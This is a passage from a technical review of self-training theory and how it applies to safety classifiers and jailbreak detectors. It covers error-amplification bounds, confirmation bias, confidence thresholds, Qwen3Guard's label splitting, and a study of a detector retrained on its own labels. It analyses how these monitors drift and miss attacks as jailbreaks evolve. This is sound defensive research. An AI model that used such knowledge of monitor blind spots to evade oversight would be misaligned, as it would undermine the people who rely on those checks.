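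$$S_t=\Big(1-\frac{m}{n_t}\Big)S_{t-1}+\frac{k}{n_t}$$

The final bound, $\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta_{n_0}$, again has the form $a/(1-b)$, with $a = \delta_{n_0}$ and $b = k/(m+k)$, the model's share of the new labels. Each model can add up to $\delta_{n_0}$ to the bias in its training data, but its bias reaches the next model only through the examples it labels. The bias can grow to at most twice $\delta_{n_0}$ if people supply half of the new labels, five times if they supply a fifth, and a hundred times if they supply one in a hundred. Without any new human labels, the theorem sets no limit.

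The tighter bound, $(1+S_t)\,\delta_{n_0}$, accounts for the initial data. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, people had labelled the first 50,000 examples, and the model labelled 4,000 of the 5,000 that each round added. With these numbers, the bound is about 2.5 times $\delta_{n_0}$ after 90 rounds, which is half its eventual limit. A large initial set takes a long time to dilute if the developer keeps it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict a number. The expected error grows linearly with the number of rounds when each round's data replace the previous round's, but stays bounded when all the data are kept for training.

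### Why the likeliest label amplifies a majority

A model can be miscalibrated even if it makes the best possible guess every time. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who can't be told apart from the pictures. The most accurate classifier labels every photo "nurse" and is right two thirds of the time. If it labels 300 new photos and the developer adds them to the original 300, the share of photos labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. Adding another 300 labeled the same way raises it to 89%.

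A model that samples its answer, labeling a random two thirds of the photos "nurse", leaves the share at 67% on average. But it mislabels about 44% of these photos, compared with 33% for a model that always answers "nurse".

A safety classifier with a threshold behaves like the first model. Suppose 60% of the messages with a certain wording are harmful and the classifier scores each of them 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, and the next model learns that this wording is always harmful. If only 40% were harmful and each message scored 0.4, the classifier would flag none of them, and the harmful category would narrow.

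Some classifiers preserve label proportions without sampling. When an image classifier fits its training data exactly, the labels it gives to a group of images it cannot tell apart often occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto rely on this property, called distributional generalization, which is still a conjecture.

It seems to have held in the first experiment, where half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the dataset had grown tenfold. Rising accuracy is therefore not evidence that a category has stayed the same.

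The second experiment went much worse. The model had to describe who was doing what in a photo, and was tested on activities for which people had labelled about 70% of the participants female. The first model already said "female" 90% of the time, so there was a 20-point error for feedback to multiply. After 16 rounds, the model said "female" 97% of the time when it had supplied 80% of the labels, and 95% when it had supplied half. In categories with a male majority, the drift went the other way, and fewer than 10% of predictions were female. Fresh human labels helped little because most of the error came from the initial training, before the model had labelled any data.

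In the third experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained partly on its own completions. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model drew each word at random from the likely candidates, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable completion. The second result exceeded the predicted bound. This does not refute the theorem, because Taori and Hashimoto estimated $\delta_{n_0}$ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low. But an operator would have to estimate it the same way, so a calculated limit could also be too low.

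Among the human-written sentences, 23% were toxic. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with random draws but fell to 11.5% with the search, so feedback can shrink a rare category as well as enlarge a majority one.

Taori and Hashimoto then trained the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. The search now ended at 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, but the model had become much worse at predicting new text. Fitting the labels closely preserves their individual mistakes as well as their proportions. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), the F1 of the self-labels on one set of speech data fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 with 50 passes over the data between labelling rounds, while ten passes gave the most reliable results.

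### Small steps and large ones

Taori and Hashimoto keep the inputs fixed, but a deployed classifier faces distribution shift. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study unlabelled data that arrive in batches, each a little further from the human-labelled data. The model labels a batch, a new model trains on these labels, and the new model labels the next batch.

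Their main proof covers linear classifiers for two classes. A cap $R$ on the size of the weights means that a classifier can be fully confident only about points at least $1/R$ from the boundary, a distance called the margin. The proof makes the following assumptions:

- For every batch, some classifier of this kind separates the classes with a loss of at most $\alpha^*$.
- Between batches, no point in either class moves further than $\rho$, which is smaller than the margin.
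- The proportion of the two classes stays the same.
- The average squared length of the inputs is at most $B^2$.

The loss $L$ is 1 for a point on the wrong side of the boundary, 0 for a point beyond the margin on the right side, and in between for points within the margin. If model $\theta$ has loss $L(\theta,P)$ on one batch, and $\theta'$ trains on $\theta$'s labels for $n$ examples from the next batch $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

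$$L(\theta',Q)\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\eta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this bound, $b$ is $2/(1-\rho R)$, which is at least 2 and grows with the size of the shift relative to the margin. Over $T$ steps the bound grows like $b^{\,T+1}$. If each shift is a fifth of the margin, $b$ is 2.5. With an initial loss of 0.1% and unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is 24% after five steps and 61% after six. After seven it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the loss.

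An upper bound may be far too pessimistic, but Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, doubling every two steps until it reaches 50%. Without any shift, the loss after $T$ rounds is at most $T+1$ times the initial loss.

One large step can still be worse than many small ones. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a perfect classifier gets every point wrong after two shifts. Self-training on the last batch cannot repair it, because all the self-labels are wrong. With small steps, the points move less than the margin, so a perfect classifier still labels them correctly. Training on those labels then restores the margin before the next shift.

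The experiments used neural networks to recognize handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and to classify American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1973 by gender. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the final batch.

| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels from the first batch only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final batch | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all batches pooled | 38.0 | 78.9 |
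| Self-training on one batch after another | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Kumar and colleagues then changed the intermediate digits, mixing in a growing share of fully rotated images instead of rotating every image a little further each time. The proportions changed as smoothly as before, but accuracy was 33.5%, no better than with a single step. This version seems closer to what happens when a new jailbreak template reaches a moderation system. The template is unlike earlier messages from the first day, and only its frequency grows gradually. That is a large shift by the measure used in the proof, however slowly the frequency rises. A series of small rewordings of one known attack fits the theory better.

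Retraining in small steps also requires a model that is accurate at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find routes through mazes. They added one room per round and made labels for the larger mazes by joining the model's own routes through smaller ones. After twelve rounds, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. The rule for joining routes was correct, so the labels were wrong only where the model's own routes were wrong.

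The two theories differ on whether rounding helps. Kumar and colleagues' method rounds each score to a plain yes or no before training. A model trained on its own probabilities would already fit them perfectly, so training would not change it. In a second run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with rounding and 44.1% with probabilities. But rounding also turned "probably a nurse" into "nurse" for every photo. A loop that adapts by rounding its answers therefore risks amplifying whichever label is more likely among ambiguous cases.

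The two classes may also shift by different amounts. *ADAPT* (2025), which applies the bound to malware detection, argues that malware changes more than ordinary software, so errors build up mainly as missed malware. The same is probably true of jailbreaks, because their writers, unlike most users, have a reason to change their prompts.

### When correct neighbours outweigh wrong labels

Under stronger assumptions about the data, $b$ can fall below 1. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove this for self-training in which the new model must fit the self-labels and also give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an example. Two examples are neighbours if they share an altered version.

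Let $P_i$ be the distribution of examples in class $i$, and let $\bar a$ be the largest share of any class that the first model mislabels. The expansion condition says that for every part $V$ of a class with $P_i(V)\le\bar a$,

$$P_i\big(\mathcal{N}(V)\big)\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(V)$ contains all the neighbours of examples in $V$, including $V$ itself. In words, any small part of a class has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its own size within that class. Wei and colleagues require $c$ to be greater than 3 and $\bar a$ to be less than a third, and they lower $c$ to $1/\bar a$ if that is smaller. They also require the classes to be separated, in that at most a share $\mu$ of examples have an altered version whose true label is different.

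Suppose 1% of a class has wrong labels and $c$ is 6. The neighbourhood of these examples makes up at least 6% of the class, so it includes at least 5% with correct labels. To keep the wrong labels, the new model would have to answer neighbours differently or extend the error to the correct 5%. Both cost it more in training than contradicting the wrong 1%. For a model that minimises the training objective, the result is

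$$\text{Err}(\text{new model})\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{first model})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

This is the recursion with $b = 2/(c-1)$, which is below 1 when $c$ is above 3. With $c = 6$ and $\mu = 0.5\%$, an error of 10% falls to at most 5.2%. If the conditions still held in every later round, this upper bound would approach 2%.

The theorem is consistent with the work of Kumar and colleagues, who assume a margin and nothing about the neighbours of a mislabelled point. It describes an ideal case, because real training may not find the minimum. Wei and colleagues checked the expansion condition on artificial images and found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours. Neighbours are harder to define in text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning.

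### Random mistakes and consistent ones

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) is a newer theoretical study of retraining when the initial labels are unreliable. The researchers start with a label for every example, flip some at random, train a model, and retrain it on its own answers for the same examples. In a simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. It brought no improvement when the classes were close together, with the same noise and number of examples. The first model can correct flipped labels far from the class boundary, where correct labels greatly outnumber them, but it corrects few near the boundary, so retraining helps little there.

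Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derive the best way to combine the given labels with the model's predictions. For two classes that each form a round Gaussian cloud, it amounts to adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale:

$$\hat y\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}\;+\;s_t\;+\;\log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the given label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $p$ is the probability that it is wrong. $s_t$ is the evidence from the model's score in round $t$, and the last term reflects how common each class is. A positive total favours the label $+1$. If one label in ten is wrong and the classes are equally common, the model should overrule a label only when its own evidence for the opposite label exceeds 90%. The given label has the same weight in every round. Most examples in ordinary self-training never had a human label, so they lack this protection.

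Both results assume that labelling errors are random and independent. If the people who chose the seed examples all wrongly considered questions about quarry blasting harmful, the labels around each mistake would repeat it, and retraining would preserve it. The self-labels alone cannot reveal such a mistake. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines methods that select the most informative features of a dataset. When the labels come from a loop, these methods rank features by how well they agree with the current labeller, and agreement with the real labels falls with successive rounds.

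Repetition can also do harm after it has helped. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse linear regression, which predicts a number, with more features than training examples. Only the first model sees real, noisy labels. Every later model learns from the previous one's predictions on new inputs. In their simplest case the data vary most along one direction, with variance $s$, and the true signal, of strength $r$, lies along it. The error from forgetting the signal after $t$ rounds is

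$$\mathcal{B}_t=r^2s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Big)^{t+1}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the ratio of features to examples, minus one. This part grows with every round, while the error due to noise shrinks towards zero. Take $r = 1$, $s = 25$, a noise variance of 1 and twice as many features as examples. Their formulas then give a total error of 1.07 before self-training, 0.62 after two rounds, 1.18 after five and 3.1 after ten.

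Wu and colleagues propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data, though their proof covers only linear regression. Repeated self-training removes noise because the noise points in a different direction each time, but it also loses weak signals sooner than strong ones. If safety classifiers behave similarly, they would lose the ability to recognize unusual forms of a harm sooner than common ones.

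### What harmful content does to these assumptions

Separation is the assumption most obviously at risk, as the Qwen Team's paired requests for a bomb and a cake illustrate. A question about explosives may also be harmless from one writer and harmful from another. If 5% of messages have a close variant with a different true label and $c$ stays at 6, Wei and colleagues' bound settles at 20%, which is too high to be useful. Their training method could even add errors, because a developer who assumes that one-word changes preserve the label would train the classifier to give the bomb and cake requests the same label.

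Expansion is also doubtful, because moderation errors tend to cover whole topics. If a classifier flags every question about quarry blasting, the neighbours of each mislabelled question are mostly other questions about quarry blasting, which are mislabelled too. The first model must also mislabel less than a third of every class, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this when one class is rare. A classifier that misses 40% of self-harm messages fails this requirement even if it labels more than 99.9% of all traffic correctly.

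The inputs also change. Attackers rewrite what a detector blocks, so the classifier influences its own future traffic, which Taori and Hashimoto's assumptions rule out. When an attack spreads, the share of harmful messages rises, which Kumar and colleagues' assumptions rule out. The guarantees no longer apply in these cases, although the loop will not necessarily drift.

The only quantity in these theorems that an operator can set directly is the share of fresh human labels. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector received none after the first month, so the stability theorem gives no limit there. More outside labels would lower $b$ but would not necessarily bring $a$ to zero. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports on a safety classifier retrained on 480 items with audited labels instead of self-labels. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but in four of five training runs it exceeded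 the limit on blocking acceptable content that applied before the traffic shifted.

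## How the choice of self-labelled examples moves the boundary

An operator who gets few fresh human labels can still choose which self-labels enter the training set. The choice matters most for rare categories. Suppose a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% labels a million messages, 1% of which are harmful. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful messages and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 48% (9,000 of 18,900).

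### What a high threshold removes

The usual remedy for such low precision is to keep only labels with a confidence above some threshold, such as 0.95. How well this works depends on calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

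$$P(\hat{y}=y \mid \hat{p}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p\in[0,1]$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's label, $y$ the true label and $\hat p$ the model's confidence. This definition pools both labels. When 99% of messages are safe, thousands of wrong flags barely change the overall accuracy, so an operator has to check the flags separately. If they are well calibrated, at least 95% of those above 0.95 are correct.

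If the classifier flags everything with a score above 0.5, its scores in the example are not well calibrated, because with calibrated scores more than half of the flags would be correct. The table shows three invented cases of how a threshold of 0.95 could affect the 18,900 flags.

| Scores of the flagged messages | Harmful kept | Harmless kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
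| Well calibrated | 3,880 | 120 | 97% |
| Overconfident, harmful flags pass twice as often | 8,100 | 4,455 | 65% |
| Overconfident, both kinds pass equally often | 8,100 | 8,910 | 48% |

To reach 95% precision, harmful flagged messages would have to pass 21 times as often as harmless ones. Even with good calibration, a model trained on the kept examples may learn a narrower category, because those in the second row include only 39% of the harmful messages, probably the most obvious ones.

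The threshold gives almost no protection against missed harm. Of the 981,100 messages the classifier labels safe, 1,000 are harmful. This 0.1% error rate is far below the 5% that the threshold allows, but those 1,000 messages are a tenth of all the harmful ones, and they can enter the training set as examples of safe content.

Calibration also depends on the proportion of messages that are harmful. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that a message is harmful. In traffic where one message in a hundred is harmful, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%, even if the messages within each class are of the same kind as before. To be 95% sure on this traffic, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.9995.

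Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models, their term for safety classifiers built on language models, on 12 public datasets. They grouped the predictions into bins by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{Acc}(B_m)-\text{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins and $N$ is the number of predictions. The lowest average gap was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, so a threshold of 0.9 would have removed few of them. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but a gap of 34.9%, so a classifier's high F1 doesn't mean its confidence scores are reliable. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

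Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can reduce the gap. With two classes, this can prevent too many labels from passing a fixed threshold, but it leaves the ranking of the messages unchanged, so it cannot move a correct flag above a wrong one.

### How a network grows confident in its own mistakes

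Training on self-labels can make confidence even less reliable. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies confirmation bias, in which a network overfits to its own wrong labels. Suppose a network gives a harmless message a 70% probability of being harmful, and a loose selection rule turns that into the label "harmful". Training then pushes the network to raise the probability, because the loss on this message falls from 0.36 at 70% to 0.05 at 95%. If the probability reaches 95%, the message meets a threshold of 0.95 in the next round, even though the network has received no new evidence about it.

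Arazo and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They gave the network human labels for 500 or 4,000 of the training images, and the network updated its own labels for the rest after every pass over the data. The table gives the percentage error on validation images.

| Training | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labels without protection | 52.4 | 11.4 |
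| At least 16 human-labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both remedies | 13.7 | 6.9 |

The network trained on batches of 100 images. With 500 human labels, an ordinary batch contained about one human-labelled image, so the self-labels dominated the training. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on the 500 human labels had a test error of 43.6%. The settings differed somewhat, but self-training without safeguards seems to have been worse than no self-training.

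The network became much more certain of its wrong answers during training, and both remedies reduced this. Some of the increase may have come from the training objective, which included a term that rewarded confident answers whether or not they were right. How well the remedies worked depended on the network's architecture. With 500 human labels and both remedies, a different architecture still had an error of 29.5%, because it fitted wrong self-labels without properly learning the human ones. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples*, a 2022 paper, reports that confirmation bias is worse with fewer human labels and suggests that it may arise mostly early in training.

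### Lower thresholds for difficult classes

A single threshold favours the classes that a network learns first. FixMatch, a widely used method for training image classifiers, typically accepts only self-labels with a confidence above 0.95. Classes that the network finds difficult then contribute few examples and may remain difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore gave each class its own threshold. In its simplest form, the threshold for class $c$ is

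$$\mathcal{T}_t(c)=\tau\,\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma_t(c')}$$

where $\tau$ is the original threshold and $\sigma_t(c)$ is the number of unlabelled examples that the network assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above $\tau$. A class with few such examples gets a lower threshold.

Zhang and colleagues gave each class its own confidence threshold for accepting self-labelled examples, and raised it as the network made more confident predictions of that class. With four human labels for each of 100 classes, this reduced the error from 46.4% to 39.9%. On house-number digits, which are not equally common, it raised the error from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000 human labels. Zhang and colleagues think the rarer digits never produced enough confident predictions to raise their thresholds, even once the network had learned them well, so the network kept accepting wrong labels.

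Harmful messages are far rarer than any of those digits. If all the labels in the example had a confidence above 0.95, the ratio would be 18,900 to 981,100 and the threshold for "harmful" would fall to about 0.02. With two classes, the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this threshold would exclude nothing, and all 9,900 wrong flags would enter the training set.

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) says that one of FlexMatch's two assumptions is that classes are equally common. Newer methods still build on FlexMatch, including the one in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026). *MarginMatch* (2023) shows images that entered the training set with wrong labels under FixMatch's fixed threshold as well as under FlexMatch's, so lower thresholds are not the only source of wrong labels.

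### Fixed shares, rebalancing and uncertain items

An operator can also take a fixed share of the most confident predictions in each round, whatever their scores. This requires only a good ranking, but the size of the share can force errors. If the operator labelled the 2% of messages with the highest harm scores as harmful, at least half of those 20,000 labels would be wrong, because only 10,000 harmful messages exist. If the operator instead ranked all predictions together by confidence, the top 2% might all be obviously safe messages, and the harmful category would get no new examples. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* describes a version in which the rounds continue until every example has a label, so doubtful predictions still become labels in later rounds.

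Class rebalancing tries to correct the shortage of rare examples. Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, observed that an image classifier trained with FixMatch on unequal classes rarely assigned an image to the rarest class but was almost always right when it did. Recall for that class was 8.4% and precision 97.7%. They therefore kept self-labels for rare classes more often than those for common ones. With $L$ classes in order from the most to the least common, and $N_l$ human-labelled examples in class $l$, the share they keep is

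$$\mu_l=\left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The rule keeps all the self-labels for the rarest class. CReST combined with a correction of the class scores raised accuracy from 59.7% to 67.7% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning* (2020) also found that self-training can help when classes differ in size, though how much depends on the imbalance.

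The 97.7% precision comes from a test set in which every class was equally common. It corresponds to about 84 correct identifications among the class's 1,000 images and two false ones among the 9,000 images in other classes. At the same rates, a classifier screening a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful, would flag 840 correctly and 220 wrongly, a precision of 79%. Two images are a very small basis for this estimate, but it shows how much of the high precision may be due to the balanced test set.

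The million-message classifier has much higher recall and much lower precision than that image classifier. If the seed examples had the same proportion of harmful messages as the traffic and $\alpha$ were 0.5, CReST would keep all 18,900 flags but only a tenth of the messages labelled safe. Harmful labels would then make up 16% of the new examples, although only 1% of the messages are harmful. Rebalancing would keep every wrong flag and make the next model more likely to predict harm.

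The added correction in CReST multiplies the model's score for each class by the ratio of that class's share of the human labels to its share of the model's predictions, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. This assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data have roughly the same mix of classes. If half of the seed examples were harmful but the classifier currently predicted harm for 2% of traffic, a message with a harm score of 0.05 would rise to 0.72. Wei, Sohn and colleagues warn that even when the mixes match, pushing the predictions further towards equal classes wrongly assigns more examples to rare classes. They therefore strengthen this push gradually over the training rounds.

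Choosing only uncertain items is the opposite of setting a high confidence threshold. It makes sense when people supply the labels, as they did for Granite Guardian, because human labels add the most on those items. If the model labels them itself, the selected labels are its least reliable. Even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong about 45% of the time when its confidence is around 0.55. Because these items lie at the boundary, their labels can easily move it in either direction.

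### Agreement between classifiers

Karisani looked for a better signal than the confidence of one network. Karisani (2023), in *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training*, points out that networks can be highly confident even about text unlike anything in their training data. A wrong label can therefore be among the first that a threshold lets through. His method trains two classifiers on different random samples, each containing 70% of the human labels and 70% of the self-labels. It scores a document $d$ by

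$$\text{Score}(d)=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-\hat H(P_i)\big)+\alpha}{\text{GJS}(P_1,\dots,P_m)+\alpha}$$

$P_i$ contains the class probabilities from classifier $i$, and $m$ is 2. The normalised entropy $\hat H$ runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. GJS, the generalised Jensen-Shannon distance, is zero when the classifiers give identical probabilities. The constant $\alpha$, which Karisani sets to 0.0001, prevents division by zero.

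This formula gives much more weight to agreement than to confidence. With entropy measured in bits, two classifiers that both give a probability of exactly 0.70 score about 142, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 score only about 15. The idea is that confidence due to poor calibration is less likely to recur when the training sample changes. But two classifiers can still agree on a mistake that is repeated throughout the seed examples.

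Karisani tested the method on tweets reporting side effects of drugs, with 500 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled tweets. Fewer than one in ten tweets in this dataset contain such a report, though most kinds of harm are rarer still. The full method had a precision of 34.4% and a recall of 54.8%. When ordinary confidence thresholds replaced agreement, precision fell to 28.9% and recall rose to 62.4%. Selecting by confidence therefore widened the category, and the classifier flagged about 2.2 tweets for every true report in the test set, compared with 1.6 with the full method.

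The order of training mattered more than the selection rule. Karisani's classifiers train on the self-labels first and the human labels last, because networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. Mixing the two kinds of label reduced F1 from 42.1% to 35.7%, while selecting self-labelled examples by ordinary confidence reduced it to 39.4%.

An earlier method does without selection by confidence altogether. Karisani and Karisani (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Self-Pretraining*, draw random unlabelled documents in every round and label them afresh, so that later models can revise earlier labels. They also try to prevent sudden changes in the scores. In each round they describe the confidence of the positive self-labels by a bell curve, and that of the negative ones by another. They then move each new curve towards the one from the previous round:

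$$\bar S_{t+1}=\alpha S_t+(1-\alpha)S_{t+1}$$

The method adjusts individual scores to fit a smoothed curve of average confidence. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if the average confidence of the positive labels jumped from 0.80 to 0.95, the adjustment would bring it back to 0.935. It dampens abrupt changes because they may come from many wrong labels at once. But a new kind of attack could cause the same change, and slow drift would hardly be corrected. The formula also constrains only the confidence of the positive labels, not their number.

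The experiment provides little evidence that this step helps. On the tweets about side effects, F1 was 42.0% with and without it, while precision was 37.6% with it and 36.5% without. The final training on human labels again had the largest effect, and removing it reduced F1 to 33.9%.

### How Qwen3Guard turned disagreement into a category

The Qwen Team changed the mix of training examples deliberately, to find texts near the boundary. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes it, the team took these steps:

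1. Split the data evenly into parts A and B.
2. Train two models on part A, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe examples.
3. Label part B with both models, and mark a text "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Train two models on part B in the same way and use them to label part A.

The report contradicts itself about how the mix of examples moved the boundary. It first says that extra safe examples made a model more permissive. A few lines later, it calls the model with extra safe examples "Strict" and says that it tends to predict "unsafe", and that the "Loose" model, with extra unsafe examples, tends to predict "safe".

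The first statement matches what probability theory predicts. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds of harm, so a text with a harm probability of 0.6 would drop to 0.43 and be classified as safe. The names or descriptions of the two models may have been swapped. A swap would not affect which texts became controversial, since the models disagree about the same texts whatever their names. But a developer who followed the second description to make a classifier stricter could make it more permissive.

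Having a model label the half of the data it was not trained on avoids a simple form of confirmation bias. A large network can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, so if it relabelled its own training data, it would tend to repeat the errors. A model trained on part A has never seen the labels in part B. If a harmless question about fireworks in part B is mislabelled by accident, the model can correct it based on the correctly labelled questions in part A.

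Mistakes that occur throughout the data remain, and the two halves may not be fully separate. The team translated its texts into 15 more languages, and if a text and its translation ended up in different halves, a model could carry a wrong label from one to the other. Repeating the exchange weakens the separation further, because the labels in each half then come partly from models trained on the other.

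The new category made the classifier easier to adapt to different policies, but did not make a fixed setting more accurate on average. The table shows F1 for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over all seven sets of English prompts.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "controversial" | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Controversial counts as unsafe | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
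| Controversial counts as safe | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| Better setting for each set | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

Most of the improvement in the last row depends on knowing which setting suits each test. An operator with a clear policy may know this, but using a single setting for all the tests did no better than the model without the new category. The tests also have only two labels, so they cannot show whether people would consider the "controversial" texts debatable.

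After creating the category, the team split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with the larger model Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The team attributes the gains to removing wrong labels. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.47 points when controversial texts counted as unsafe and by 1.10 when they counted as safe. On replies, the gains were 0.50 and 0.76 points, respectively. The 0.47-point gain comes entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, and the small changes on the other six sets cancel out.

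## What happened to detectors retrained on their own labels

The Qwen Team corrected the labels of a fixed collection of texts. A deployed detector, however, receives new texts every week, and its wrong labels can repeatedly end up in its training data. Piet and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback using ten months of jailbreak prompts, with human labels for only the first month.

### Nine months without new human labels

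Piet and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 to sort prompts into jailbreaks and benign requests. After the first month, they used the current detector to label each week's prompts, then trained a new detector on everything collected so far.

Each detector scores a week's prompts before any model has trained on them. Unlike textbook self-training, the loop has no step that selects which prompts to train on. At one point the paper describes the method as retraining on high-confidence predictions, but in its account of the experiments, every prompt enters the training set.

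The main comparison set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of benign prompts. The self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same share as a detector retrained every week on the true labels. A detector that never retrained caught 95.8%. These are averages over ten runs, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points for self-training. Errors showed no sign of building up. In the last month, the self-trained detector still caught 99.7%, while the fixed one had dropped to 94.5%.

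Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow change. The fixed detector's confidence in its verdicts on jailbreaks fell gradually, so most new attacks were still classified correctly when they first appeared. If a new attack scores 0.7, the loop labels it a jailbreak, and the next detector, trained on that label, will probably score it and its variants higher. This is the favourable case in the gradual-shift theory of Kumar and colleagues.

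### Where self-labels did worse

The loop was much less successful with fewer seeds, a smaller model or only part of the data. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Human labels and training | Never retrained | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, retrained weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week, retrained weekly | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
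| One week, retrained monthly | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| One week, retrained every two months | 98.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| One month, only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0 | 97.8 | not reported |
| One month, frozen model with a trained final layer | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| One month, TinyLlama, a model a third the size | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |

The last column shows that the models could learn the new attacks. The frozen model did slightly better than the fully trained one with true labels, but retraining it on its own labels made it worse than not retraining it.

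Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Piet and colleagues repeated only the main comparison, where the fixed detector's 98.0% had a margin of error of two points. A single run at 97.5% or 97.8% therefore does not show that self-training did harm. The gap of more than two points between self-labels and true labels is harder to dismiss.

The result for the one-week seed also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector that retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3%, while the fixed one caught 95.5%. Retraining monthly gave 95.6% and retraining every two months gave 95.5%, so at this threshold self-training either helped or made no difference.

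Moving from 0.3% to 1% improved the fixed detector by 2.5 points but the self-trained one by only 0.2. The attacks that the self-trained detector missed must have scored well below the threshold. This is probably because the loop had added such attacks to the training data labeled as benign, and later detectors learned to give them very low scores. An operator who discovered the problem could not fix it by lowering the threshold slightly.

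Retraining less often seems to hurt mainly when the detector starts out weak. When the detector started with a month of human labels, monthly self-training did as well as weekly self-training in the final month. When it started with a week of labels, the score fell with each longer interval between retrainings, as one would expect if a less accurate detector has to label prompts that have changed more.

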